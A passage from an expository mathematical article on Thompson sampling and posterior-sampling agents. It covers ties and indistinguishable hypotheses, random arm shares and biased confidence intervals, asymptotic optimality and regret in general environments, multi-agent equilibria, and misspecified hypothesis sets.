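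Garrabrant's geometric version goes wrong in a more interesting way. If either path counts as a right choice when they tie, the walker is certain to be right under the true hypothesis and is right under the wolves hypothesis with probability p, the chance of taking the known path. The geometric expectation is then 1^0.1 × p^0.9, which is largest when the walker always takes the known path. Thompson sampling with a coin flip takes it only 95% of the time. More generally, let *q_a* and *q_b* be the weights of the hypotheses under which *a* alone or *b* alone is best. Maximising

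$$q_a \log p_a + q_b \log(1-p_a)$$

gives *p_a* = *q_a*/(*q_a* + *q_b*). The hypotheses with a tie drop out, and the rest divide the choices among themselves. Thompson sampling maximises Garrabrant's quantity only if the agent also breaks ties in that proportion, and here that means never testing the new path.

The convergence proof needs only a small change. Call an action optimal if no other action has a higher expected reward under the truth, and let Δ be the gap in expected reward between the optimal actions and the best of the others. When a rival favours an action that is not optimal, the earlier calculation still applies, and the rival's prediction errors for that action and an optimal one add up to at least Δ. If the tie-breaking rule is fixed, or picks among the tied actions with equal probability, the rest of the proof is unchanged. It then shows that the probability of taking *an*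 optimal action goes to one.

Ties among the inferior actions make no difference. *Optimal Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (2015) finds a similar pattern for an agent that takes several actions in each round. If the agent picks three of five actions with success rates of 80%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 30%, the paper's regret theorem holds, because the ties do not affect which three are best. If the rates are 80%, 70%, 60%, 60% and 30%, two actions tie for third place. The theorem does not cover this case, because the agent can take both tied actions in the same round, which makes the regret harder to analyse.

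### Two hypotheses that the data cannot separate

The odds between two observationally equivalent hypotheses stop changing, as they did between H1 and H3 in the medical example. That did no harm, because treatment A was best under both.

An agent whose odds have frozen can still learn later. Suppose the new path succeeds 80% of the time under both of two equally weighted hypotheses, while the known path succeeds 50% of the time under one and 30% under the other. The walker takes the new path every day and learns nothing about the known one, whose exact success rate doesn't yet affect the choice. Then a flood closes the new path, and somebody opens another that succeeds 40% of the time under both hypotheses. The hypotheses now differ over which path is best, so the walker takes the known path about every other day and starts collecting evidence about it.

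A tie is harmful when the hypotheses predict the same observations but have different best actions. For example, a doctor has two drugs that each relieve symptoms in 70% of patients, but one also does damage that appears only years later, when the doctor no longer sees the patient. The doctor has two hypotheses about which drug is harmful, each with weight one half. For each patient, the doctor draws one hypothesis and prescribes the drug that is safe under it. The results never change the weights, so half of the patients keep getting the harmful drug. The doctor would learn no more with another decision rule, because neither drug produces evidence the doctor can see about which one is harmful.

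The proof for immediate rewards excludes this case by assuming that the agent observes the reward. Garrabrant makes the same assumption and calls it a "substantial philosophical assumption". Ortega and Braun do not make it, so the data may not show how well a policy is doing. They therefore need their consistency condition, which requires that hypotheses the agent cannot tell apart eventually share a policy.

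Their argument for the condition starts from two hypotheses that agree about some of the situations the agent could get into and disagree about the others. Suppose each hypothesis's policy keeps the agent in the situations where the hypotheses agree. Then those situations must be preferable to the others under both hypotheses, and the designer can ignore the others when choosing a policy. The remaining situations are the same under both hypotheses, so a designer who applies the same standard to each should choose the same policy for both.

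The last step fails for the two drugs because the hypotheses predict the same observations for the doctor but different damage, and the right choice depends on the damage. It can also fail when actions tie. If both paths succeed half the time under both hypotheses, the walker might break the tie towards the known path under one hypothesis and towards the new path under the other. The action probabilities then never converge to the true policy, and Ortega and Braun's theorem does not apply. Both paths are optimal, though, so the walker loses no expected reward.

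Some hypotheses look alike only because the agent stops following a policy too soon. Ortega and Braun allow for this when they define a distinguishable rival. They assume that the agent follows the true policy in each round with at least some fixed probability, which guarantees uninterrupted runs of every length eventually, though long runs can take a very long time to appear. If that probability is 0.1, a given stretch of five rounds is an uninterrupted run with probability 1 in 100,000. The rival counts as distinguishable if, under these conditions, the expected log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the rival grows without bound. It is not enough for their predictions to keep differing.

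### A gap that shrinks over time

Suppose the known path always succeeds half the time, while on day *t* the new path really succeeds with probability 1/2 + *g_t*. Under a rival hypothesis the new path also succeeds half the time, and the walker takes the known path when the two tie. The truth starts with a weight of 0.1 and the rival with 0.9. How much evidence does a trip on the new path provide? The average gain in the log-likelihood ratio, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural, is

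$$\left(\tfrac12+g\right)\ln(1+2g)+\left(\tfrac12-g\right)\ln(1-2g)\;\approx\;2g^2.$$

A gap of 0.1 yields about 0.02 nats per trip, and a gap of 0.01 only about 0.0002. (If the rival put the new path as far below one half as the truth puts it above, a trip would yield four times as much. That would change the numbers below, but not which totals are finite.)

We can compare gaps of 1/*t* with gaps of 1/√*t*, starting on day 10 to keep the probabilities below one.

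| | Gap 1/*t* | Gap 1/√*t* |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from daily trips up to day 10,000 | 0.21 nats | 14 nats |
| Evidence from daily trips up to day 1,000,000 | 0.21 nats | 23 nats |
| Most the walker can lose by day 10,000 | 7 trips | 194 trips |
| Most the walker can lose by day 1,000,000 | 12 trips | 1,994 trips |

With gaps of 1/*t*, the evidence adds up to 0.21 nats on average, even if the walker takes the new path every day forever. This multiplies the odds on the truth by 1.23, from 1:9 to about 1:7.3. The variance of the log-likelihood ratio totals about 0.42, so a typical run ends within a factor of two of those odds. Because both totals are finite, a theorem Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 implies that the likelihood ratio converges to a positive number with probability one, so the rival keeps some of its weight for good. Under Thompson sampling, the walker takes the new path only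 about one day in ten, so the weights hardly move.

The new path is better every day, yet the walker keeps taking the known one most of the time, so the claim that the probability of an optimal action goes to one is false here. The rival hypothesis makes different predictions from the true one every day, but the total expected evidence against it is finite, so it still lies in what Ortega and Braun call the core of the true hypothesis.

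When the gap on day *t* is 1/√*t*, a trip yields about 2/*t* nats, and the total from daily trips grows without limit. By day 10,000, daily trips would multiply the odds on the truth by about a million. The walker doesn't take the new path daily, but the truth's weight always stays above some positive number, so the chance of taking the new path does too. The walker therefore collects at least a fixed fraction of an unlimited total, which is enough to rule out the rival with probability one. A fading schedule of exploration could fail here. An agent that tried the new path on day *t* with probability 1/√*t*, and otherwise stayed on the known one, would collect only about 1.3 nats in all.

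So the rival hypothesis survives in the case where following it loses the fewest trips. With gaps of 1/*t*, a walker who is wrong every day from day 10 to day 10,000 loses 7 successful trips. With gaps of 1/√*t*, the walker eventually finds the truth, but early bad luck can delay this for a long time and lose the walker far more trips.

Learning and loss are related in much the same way when the gap between two actions' mean rewards is small but constant. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, note that telling the two actions apart takes about 1/Δ² trials, where Δ is the gap. For an agent with 10,000 rounds, this gives the following rough figures.

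| Gap | Trials needed to detect it | Loss over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

Suppose the agent has 10,000 rounds. It can detect a gap of 0.1 between two actions' expected rewards after trying the worse action about a hundred times, and each trial adds 0.1 to its regret. It cannot detect a gap of 0.001, but choosing the worse action every time would add up to a regret of only 10. With *n* rounds, the hardest gap is near 1/√*n*, which is just too small to detect but large enough to matter. No rule can keep its expected regret below *c*√*n* for every gap, where *c* is a fixed positive constant.

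### Two actions that are equally good in fact

Suppose now that the gap is exactly zero. In the first example, the tie was one of the walker's hypotheses, with its own weight. Most bandit agents start from a continuous prior, such as one under which each treatment's cure rate could be any number between 0 and 1. Exact equality then has prior probability zero, so every hypothesis the agent draws has a single best action and the tie-breaking rule is never used.

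It seems natural to expect that two equally good treatments would each get about half the patients. Kalvit and Zeevi prove that this can fail badly. Take two treatments that always cure, and a doctor who starts with a uniform prior for each cure rate. After *n_A* cures with A and *n_B* with B, the doctor's draw for A has the same distribution as the largest of *n_A* + 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, and the draw for B as the largest of *n_B* + 1. The overall largest is equally likely to be any of the *n_A* + *n_B* + 2 numbers, so

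$$P(\text{next patient gets A}) = \frac{n_A+1}{n_A+n_B+2}.$$

The treatment that is ahead is more likely to be chosen again. If the first patient gets A, the second gets it with probability 2/3, and if the second does too, the third gets it with probability 3/4. This process is called Pólya's urn, and it makes every possible number of patients on A equally likely. With ten patients, the chance that A gets none of them is 1/11, the same as the chance that it gets exactly five. In the long run, A's share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so there is a 20% chance that one of the treatments ends up with less than a tenth of the patients.

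If both treatments always fail, the same reasoning applies to the smallest number instead of the largest. The chance that A comes next is then (*n_B* + 1)/(*n_A* + *n_B* + 2), which favours the treatment the doctor has used less, and each treatment's share converges to one half.

Kalvit and Zeevi's proof covers only these two extremes. They ran 20,000 simulations of 10,000 rounds each for treatments that cure half of patients, and the shares spread over the whole range from almost none to almost all. They compared this with the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB. UCB adds a bonus to each action's average reward so far and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. They prove that under UCB each of two equally good actions gets half the rounds in the long run.

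Han (2026), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved a general result for bandits with noisy rewards and an agent that uses normal priors. An action whose mean reward is Δ below the best gets close to 2σ² log *T*/Δ² of the first *T* rounds, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and a unique best action gets nearly all of the rest. The random variation in both counts becomes negligible as *T* grows. When several actions tie for best, their shares of the rounds stay random however large *T* is. The distribution of these shares depends only on how many actions tie, and Han describes it with a stochastic differential equation.

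In Han's noisy setting, only the distribution of the share across runs settles. The equation implies that the share in a single run keeps drifting, ever more slowly, on the scale of the logarithm of time, so it typically changes as much between rounds 10,000 and 100,000 as between rounds 100,000 and 1,000,000. With treatments that always cure, however, each run does settle on a random share.

The shares do not even out because two sources of randomness have the same size. After *n* trials, an action's average reward is typically off by about σ/√*n*, and the agent's draw for that action also has a standard deviation of about σ/√*n*. An action with an unlucky average therefore gets noticeably fewer trials, so its average takes longer to recover. In UCB, the bonus is larger than the typical error by a factor that grows with time, so bad luck has little effect on the agent's choices.

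None of this reduces the reward, since every choice is optimal. It may still matter to a supplier who gets a tenth of the orders despite being as good as the only other supplier. The problem also doesn't require exact equality. Kalvit and Zeevi report that in simulations of other versions of Thompson sampling, the share of choices each option gets is also random when the gap between the options is about 1/√*n*, as it might be in a trial of two similar vaccines.

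### What this does to confidence intervals

The usual 95% confidence interval for an action's mean reward is the sample average plus or minus 1.96σ/√*n*. It assumes that the standardised error of the average is normally distributed, which is a good approximation when the number of trials does not depend on the results. If it does depend on them, the sample average can be biased. Suppose a doctor tries a treatment that cures half of all patients, and tries it a second time only if the first patient recovers. The observed cure rate is 0% with probability 1/2, 50% with probability 1/4 and 100% with probability 1/4. Its average is 37.5%, below the true 50%, because the doctor collects more data only after a recovery, so a later success never offsets an initial failure.

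Thompson sampling does this in a milder form. The effect fades when one action is clearly best, because the number of trials of each action becomes nearly predictable, but it never fades between equally good actions. Han simulated the limiting distribution of the standardised error for two equally good actions and found that the middle 95% runs from −2.57 to 1.90, with a median of −0.22. Interpolating in Han's figures suggests that the ordinary interval misses the true mean about 10% of the time instead of 5%, and that in roughly three quarters of those misses the interval lies too low.

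One remedy is to correct the interval without changing the agent's behaviour. With these figures, the interval should extend from 1.90 standard errors below the sample average to 2.57 above it. Han's printed formula appears to have these two distances swapped, which would reduce coverage to about 91%. The corrected intervals do well in Han's simulations, but 100 runs per setting are too few to reliably distinguish 91% coverage from 95%.

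The correction also depends on how many actions tie for best, which the experimenter doesn't know. The exact number matters less than whether there is a tie at all, since the upper limit only moves from 1.90 with two tied actions to 1.78 with six, and the lower limit barely moves. A cautious experimenter could use limits of 1.96 below and 2.57 above for every action, which make the interval long enough whether or not the action ties with another.

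### Changing the rule so that the shares even out

The other remedy is to change the rule. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) multiplies the variance of each draw by a factor γ, so that the randomness of the draws is much larger than the errors in the averages. Over a long series of trials, the error of an average repeatedly reaches about √(2 log log *T*/*n*), so γ has to grow faster than log log *T*. The proof also requires γ to grow more slowly than √(log *T*) and allows at most two actions to tie for best. Under these conditions, the tied actions share the rounds equally in the long run, and ordinary confidence intervals become valid again.

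Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, extended the result to any number of tied actions and relaxed the upper limit considerably, requiring only slower growth than *T*/(log *T*)². To explain the result, they start with the case where the errors in the averages no longer matter and only the noise in the draws decides which action wins. With two actions, each then wins half the time regardless of how often the agent has tried it, so their shares even out. With three or more, actions the agent has tried less win more often because their draws spread more widely. An action that the agent has almost never tried would win nearly half of the rounds against two well-tried ones until its share caught up.

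They also analyse a second repair that keeps the ordinary variance but adds a bonus to each draw,

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\beta \log T}{n}},$$

where *n* is the number of times the agent has tried the action. If one of two equally good actions falls behind, its bonus becomes the larger of the two and the agent soon returns to it. Here β has to grow without limit, but may do so as slowly as one likes, provided that β log *T* grows more slowly than *T*. With β = 1 the bonus would be the standard one in UCB. When *T* is 10,000 and β is log log *T*, or about 2.2, the bonus is more than six times the standard deviation of the draw it is added to. What is left is closer to UCB with some noise than to Thompson sampling.

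Both repairs make the agent take inferior actions more often, by a factor of about γ or β. Yan and Zhong call the added regret mild because a factor of about log log *T* would be enough, although their own condition on the variance requires slightly faster growth. In practice the added regret can be substantial. Halder and colleagues simulated four actions with mean rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 over 10,000 rounds, and obtained accurate intervals with γ = 4(log *T*)^0.4, which is about 9.7. According to the long-run formulas, the regret in that problem is about 55 for ordinary Thompson sampling and about 540 for the repaired rule. The repaired rule also no longer does probability matching.

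## Proofs for infinitely many hypotheses and lasting consequences

The proof for a finite list of hypotheses relies on two simplifications. Because there are finitely many rivals, their total weight goes to zero if each rival's weight goes to zero. And because each reward arrives immediately, one action is enough to test a hypothesis. Leike and colleagues need neither simplification. Their list can be countably infinite, such as all environments a computer program could simulate, and an action today can change what the agent can do a year from now. They still assume that the truth is on the list with a prior above zero, that there are finitely many actions and possible observations, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

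When actions have delayed effects, it makes more sense to compare whole policies than single actions. The value of a policy at time *t* is

$$V_t = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k r_k\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k,$$

where r_k is the reward in round *k* and γ_k is how much the agent cares about that round. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1. Without it, all values would shrink to zero as the discount weights ran out, and every policy would look optimal in the end.

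### Why the agent sticks with a draw

Suppose one of the walker's hypotheses is that a ten-day route leads to a rich valley and that going only part of the way gains nothing. This hypothesis has weight 0.1, and under every other hypothesis, staying at home is best. If the walker redraws a hypothesis every morning, the probability of completing the route on a given attempt is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Keeping each draw for ten days raises that probability to 0.1.

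Leike and colleagues have the agent follow each draw for one effective horizon, the number of rounds until the remaining discount weight falls to a small fraction ε of its current value. If each round counts 0.99 times as much as the one before and ε is 0.01, the horizon is 459 rounds, and nothing after that can change the value by more than 0.01. The agent lowers ε towards zero over time, so the runs slowly get longer, reaching 917 rounds at ε = 0.0001.

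Any agent that succeeds on every such list must run long tests. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a path that takes a whole effective horizon to walk and has a high reward at the end only if somebody has unlocked it. There is one hypothesis for each possible unlocking date. An agent that reaches the end on day 1,000 and finds nothing has no evidence against the hypothesis that the path opens on day 1,001, so it has to walk the full length again and again.

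By Leike's account, Laurent Orseau proved that a Bayes-optimal planner is not asymptotically optimal if its list of possible environments includes all computable ones. The planner eventually rates its current strategy as good enough and stops testing. If the environment changes after that, the planner doesn't detect the change, and in Orseau's example its value stays 1/2 below the best possible forever.

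The runs can also have random lengths. Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022), in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, study an agent that makes a new draw in each round with probability 1 − γ, where γ is its discount factor. A run then lasts 1/(1 − γ) rounds on average, and its expected total undiscounted reward equals the discounted value of the policy the agent follows during it.

Their environments have finite numbers of states, *S*, and actions, *A*. They are also weakly communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it leaves for good whatever it does. For *T* rounds, Xu and colleagues set the redraw probability to √(SA/T) and prove that regret, averaged over the prior, grows no faster than τS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. τ is an upper bound on how far the best policy's expected total reward can differ from its long-run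 average rate times the number of rounds. With 10 states, 4 actions and 4 million rounds, the agent redraws about once every 316 rounds, and the expression comes to 40,000τ, or 0.01τ per round. If γ stays fixed, regret per round may not fall to zero, so the designer has to raise γ over time.

### The theorem and its proof

Leike and colleagues prove that for every environment on the list, if that environment is the true one, the expected shortfall

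$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_t - V^{TS}_t\big]$$

goes to zero, where V\* is the best value attainable from the agent's present position and V^TS is the value of Thompson sampling. The theorem needs no minimum gap and no special rule for ties. It also agrees with the earlier example in which the gap shrinks like 1/*t*. The rival survives there, but the loss from following it goes to zero.

For an intuitive explanation, Leike sorts the hypotheses into good ones, whose policies are close to optimal in the true environment, and ones that are too optimistic or too pessimistic about the attainable reward. As with finitely many hypotheses, the agent finds evidence against the optimistic ones by acting on them, and against the pessimistic ones by acting on the good ones. This argument is fairly easy to make rigorous in deterministic environments. With random rewards, a disappointing result may just be bad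 luck, so the actual proof uses a different argument.

The proof first shows that each hypothesis's weight converges with probability one, and that the weight of the true hypothesis does not go to zero. Even when the list of hypotheses is infinite, a finite group eventually holds all but a small share δ of the weight, and each member's weight always stays above some positive number w_min.

Next, the remaining hypotheses come to agree about the results of the agent's own policy. This follows from a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If the truth has a positive prior, the agent's averaged predictions about these results converge to the true probabilities, even for events far in the future. A hypothesis that kept making clearly different predictions would lose its weight.

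The last step extends this agreement to each policy the agent might draw. The agent's own policy is a random choice among the policies that are optimal under each hypothesis. The next effective horizon may include a second draw, so the agent follows any given hypothesis's policy throughout with probability at least w_min². If the predictions of the true hypothesis and another hypothesis differed by *d* for the results of that policy, they would differ by at least w_min² × *d* for the results of the agent's own policy. That difference goes to zero, so *d* does too.

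Now let μ be the truth, ρ the hypothesis the agent has drawn, and π_μ and π_ρ the best policies under each. Suppose μ and ρ agree to within *c* about the value of both policies. Then

$$V_\mu(\pi_\mu) \le V_\rho(\pi_\mu) + c \le V_\rho(\pi_\rho) + c \le V_\mu(\pi_\rho) + 2c.$$

The middle inequality holds because π_ρ is the best policy under ρ. By following the drawn hypothesis, the agent therefore loses at most 2*c* in the true environment, and *c* becomes as small as we like. The agent still has a small chance of drawing a hypothesis outside the finite group, or one that doesn't yet agree with the truth, so the theorem is about the expected shortfall.

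The proof does not show how long any of this takes. The number w_min depends on chance and can be extremely small. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for lists this general. The proof also doesn't cover continuous priors, because it divides by the prior probability of the true hypothesis, which is usually zero under such priors.

The theorem also does not imply that the agent identifies the true hypothesis, since observationally equivalent hypotheses can keep their weight. Leike and colleagues contrast Thompson sampling with Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which in some phases chooses actions for the information it expects them to yield. BayesExp learns to predict the results of every policy, including bad ones. In the medical example, it would find out whether treatment B cures 0% or 10% of patients, which Thompson sampling never does. But it would have to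 give B to more patients to find out, even though A is better either way.

### Tests that never stop

The expected shortfall can go to zero even if the agent keeps making large mistakes. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter introduced strong and weak asymptotic optimality in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), and later work added two more kinds.

| Kind | What happens to the shortfall | Proved for Thompson sampling in 2016? |
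|---|---|---|
| Strong | It goes to zero with probability one | No, a counterexample exists |
| In mean | Its expected value goes to zero | Yes |
| In probability | The chance that it exceeds any fixed amount goes to zero | Yes |
| Weak | Its average over all rounds so far goes to zero with probability one | Left open |

Optimality in mean and optimality in probability are equivalent here because the shortfall always lies between 0 and 1. Strong optimality implies all the others, but neither optimality in mean nor weak optimality implies the other. An agent that makes mistakes only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can be weakly optimal, but it isn't optimal in mean.

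For the reverse case, suppose time is divided into blocks, with block *n* running from round 2ⁿ to just before round 2ⁿ⁺¹, and the agent makes mistakes throughout block *n* with probability 1/*n*, independently of the other blocks. The chance of a mistake in round *t* goes to zero as *t* grows. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, so with probability one the agent makes mistakes throughout infinitely many blocks. At the end of each of these blocks, it has made mistakes in at least half of all rounds so far.

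The counterexample to strong optimality can be restated with the walker, who earns 1/2 a day by staying in the valley. The walker can instead take a road over a pass, earning nothing on the first day. At the pass, the walker can turn back, which earns nothing that day, or go on. Under the true hypothesis, the road beyond the pass is a dead end, and going on wastes one more day than turning back. Under rival *k*, the road opens on day *k* and leads to a place where the walker earns 1 a day. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the valley has a value of 0.5, while setting out has a value of 0.9² = 0.81 if the road is open. Setting out is therefore the better choice under every rival whose opening date has passed.

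A walker who finds the road closed on day *t* has refuted every rival with an opening date up to *t*. Rivals with later dates lose no weight. When one of those dates arrives, the trip becomes optimal under that rival, whose weight is at least its prior. Each draw then has at least a fixed chance of sending the walker out, so the walker eventually goes with probability one. The trip refutes a few more rivals, but the same thing happens with later ones, so the walker makes infinitely many useless trips.

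At the pass, turning back is best, with a value of 0.9/2 = 0.45. But the walker is committed to the drawn hypothesis and goes on, which has a value of at most 0.81/2 = 0.405. This shortfall of at least 0.045 recurs forever, so it can't converge to zero.

This is compatible with the theorem because the trips become rarer. Suppose the truth has a prior of 1/2 and rival *k* has a prior of 1/(2*k*(*k* + 1)). Once the walker has found the road closed on day 98, the remaining rivals have a combined weight of 1/100. Once the walker has found it closed on day 9,998, that weight is down to 1/10,000. The chance of being at the pass on any given day goes to zero, and so does the expected shortfall.

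The mistake at the pass happens only because the walker cannot redraw there. A late redraw would almost certainly pick the true hypothesis, and the walker would turn back. Leike and colleagues expect that redrawing in every round could make Thompson sampling strongly optimal, given strong assumptions about discounting. But Leike notes that redrawing that often is very inefficient in practice, and the ten-day route shows why.

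### From value to regret

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent's value with the best it can still attain. Regret also counts what the agent has already lost, including opportunities. Without further assumptions, regret can grow in proportion to time, because one early mistake may lead into a trap.

Leike and colleagues therefore assume recoverability:

$$\sup_\pi \Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[V^*_t] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V^*_t]\,\Big| \to 0.$$

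Suppose one agent follows the optimal policy π\* from the start, and another follows any policy π, however bad, until round *t* and then switches to π\*. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected values from round *t* onwards goes to zero as *t* grows.

Whether an environment is recoverable depends partly on the discounting. Suppose a lost walker can always get back in three days, earning 0 on each of those days instead of 1. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the walker loses 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the attainable value no matter how late this happens, so the environment isn't recoverable. Now suppose the discount weight of day *t* is e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the walker more far-sighted over time. The walker then loses about 3/(2√*t*) of the value, which is 1.5% on day 10,000 and 0.15% on day 1,000,000. If the effective horizon keeps growing, every weakly communicating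 environment with finitely many states is recoverable.

The theorem shows that regret divided by the number of rounds goes to zero if the true environment is recoverable and the discounting meets three conditions. Every round must have a positive discount weight, the weights must never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than time. If some rounds had no weight, the agent would have no reason to avoid losses in them. If the weights rose and fell, the agent could similarly make its serious mistakes in rounds with low weights. And if the horizon grew in proportion to time, a single test could last a tenth as long as the agent's whole past, and such tests could keep adding a fixed fraction to the total loss.

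The proof combines recoverability with optimality in mean. Recoverability means that the agent's position is eventually worth almost as much as if it had acted optimally from the start. Under optimality in mean, the agent gets almost all of that value. Its discounted reward is therefore nearly as high as that of any other policy, and the conditions on discounting extend this result to undiscounted sums of rewards.

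The converse is false, because regret can grow slowly even when the agent's value never converges to the optimum. If one arm of a bandit always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, an agent that pulls the bad arm only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of 20 after a million rounds. Yet with a constant discount factor of 0.9, its value is at least 0.1 below the optimum in each of those rounds, however late the round.

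The theorem gives no rate for regret either. A regret of *m*/log *m* after *m* rounds, or about 72,000 after a million rounds, would satisfy it. Xu and colleagues' bound is much more informative, but it requires a finite number of states and applies only to regret averaged over the prior.

### Strong optimality with a different agent

Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but in 2016 it was still unknown whether a randomised policy could be. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) showed that one can, with an agent called Inq. Inq usually takes the Bayes-optimal action, but occasionally takes a step of an "expedition", a plan chosen to yield as much information as possible. The probability of taking a step of an *m*-step expedition is the smaller of 1/(*m*²(*m*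 + 1)) and a constant times the information the expedition is expected to yield. Exploration fades away because there is only a finite amount of information to gain.

Inq decides at random at every step whether to continue an expedition, so it never commits to a long and harmful test as Thompson sampling does at the pass. The drawback is that Inq is very unlikely to complete a long expedition. In a given five-step expedition, it takes each step with probability at most 1/150, so it completes the expedition this way with probability at most about 1 in 76 billion.

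The proof also requires a bounded effective horizon. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent can be strongly optimal in all computable environments without one. But with a bounded horizon, an environment where recovery always takes three days fails the recoverability assumption, so the regret theorem doesn't apply there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that even an agent in a trap counts as strongly optimal.

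Cohen and colleagues describe the 2016 result for Thompson sampling as weak asymptotic optimality, but Leike's group proved asymptotic optimality in mean and left open whether the weak kind holds. Cohen's group also compared the agents in simulated grids with one hidden source of reward, averaging over 50 runs. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid, but Thompson sampling did worse than the other two on a 20 × 20 grid. This is probably because the simulated agents could plan only six steps ahead. When Thompson sampling drew a hypothesis that placed the reward farther away than that, the agent moved at random. The agent in the theorem has no such limit, because it always finds the best policy for the hypothesis it has drawn.

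### Several learners in one game

To each player in a game, the other players are part of the environment. The 2016 theorem therefore applies if each player's list includes the environment that the others create. This is hard to arrange when all the players are learning, because each player's list has to include learners whose own lists include that player. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem.

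*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can query about the output probabilities of other programs, including those that use the same device. When a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random, with probabilities that keep all its answers consistent. The list of all environments that programs with this oracle can produce includes those created by players who use Thompson sampling over that list. The prior weights must add up to one, and a program with the oracle must be able to calculate them as precisely as needed. Otherwise, a draw might never finish.

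Optimality in mean then applies to every player. For any computable game and any ε above zero, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of the best response to the others goes to one. When every player's strategy is within ε of the best response, the players are in an ε-Nash equilibrium. They don't need to know the rules, or even that other players exist. The result first appeared in a 2016 conference version of the paper, and Wyeth and colleagues give more complete proofs.

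Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players each show heads or tails in every round, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Either player can secure an expected value of 1/2 by tossing the coin to choose a side, so a player within ε of a best response has a value of at least 1/2 − ε. The two values add to 1, so both end up within ε of 1/2.

The strategies in the theorem are only limit-computable: a program can approximate them better and better, but there is no general way to compute how close the approximation is. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Defecting forever is an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't rule out Thompson samplers settling into it, even if their own early tests ended the cooperation.

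## When no hypothesis in the set is true

Every proof so far assumes that the true hypothesis is on the agent's list with a prior above zero. In practice, the list often consists of a few simplified models that are all wrong in some way, which is called misspecification. The agent then can't find the true hypothesis, and the question is what it finds instead.

### The closest hypothesis

Suppose first that the agent's actions have no effect on the data. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that the posterior then concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) builds on this result. For example, say a treatment cures 50% of patients, but the doctor considers only cure rates of 70% and 20%. Their divergences from the truth are 0.087 and 0.223 nats, so each patient adds 0.136 nats on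 average to the log odds on 70%. After a hundred patients, the odds are typically around 800,000 to 1, and the doctor is nearly certain of a cure rate that is false, though closer to the truth than 20%.

If two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, their weights don't settle. Suppose the true rate is 50% and a doctor considers only 30% and 70%. On average the data favor neither, so the log odds follow a random walk. After 10,000 patients, there is a 98% chance that the doctor is more than 95% sure of one of them, but the doctor will eventually favor the other, and will keep switching between them indefinitely.

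When the agent acts, its beliefs affect which data it collects, and the closest hypothesis depends on those data. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo proposed in 2016, the agent's action is best under its beliefs, and those beliefs give weight only to the hypotheses closest to the truth on the data this action produces. These hypotheses can make badly wrong predictions about other actions.

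Dai and colleagues apply this to a monopolist who misjudges how strongly customers react to the price. Suppose customers buy 15 − 2*p* units on average at price *p*, but the seller is sure that they buy *a* − *p* and is unsure only about *a*. The seller then thinks the best price is *a*/2, which is 5 if *a* = 10. At that price customers buy 5 units on average, as *a* = 10 predicts, so the seller stays at 5 and earns 25, although a price of 3.75 would earn 28.1.

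### Two wrong hypotheses and two actions

With Thompson sampling, beliefs may never reach this kind of equilibrium. For example, a walker might be sure that one of two paths is good and the other bad, when both are rather bad.

| | Prior weight | Left path succeeds | Right path succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis L | 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| Hypothesis R | 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| Truth | not on the list | 40% | 30% |

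Acting on either hypothesis produces, on average, evidence for the other. A walker who trusts L takes the left path, where 40% of trips succeed. That is closer to the 20% that R predicts than to the 80% that L predicts. Each success multiplies the odds on L by 4 and each failure divides them by 4, so the log odds on L fall by 0.28 per trip on average. A walker who trusts R takes the right path, where 30% of trips succeed, and the log odds on L rise by 0.55 per trip on average.

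The inequality that protected the truth's weight in the earlier proofs doesn't help here. On average, a trip on the left path multiplies the odds on R by 2.5 and the odds on L by 1.75. Neither ratio is a supermartingale, because neither compares a hypothesis with the truth.

Dai and colleagues prove that, with normally distributed rewards, the weights in such a case keep moving forever, but their probability distribution settles down. It approaches a fixed distribution that covers the whole range between 0 and 1. The proof finds the weight at which the two effects cancel on average and shows that, whenever the log odds are far from that point, their squared distance from it is expected to shrink. The log odds therefore can't escape to infinity in either direction. (The walker's odds are always powers of 4, so in this example it is the share of days spent at each weight that settles.)

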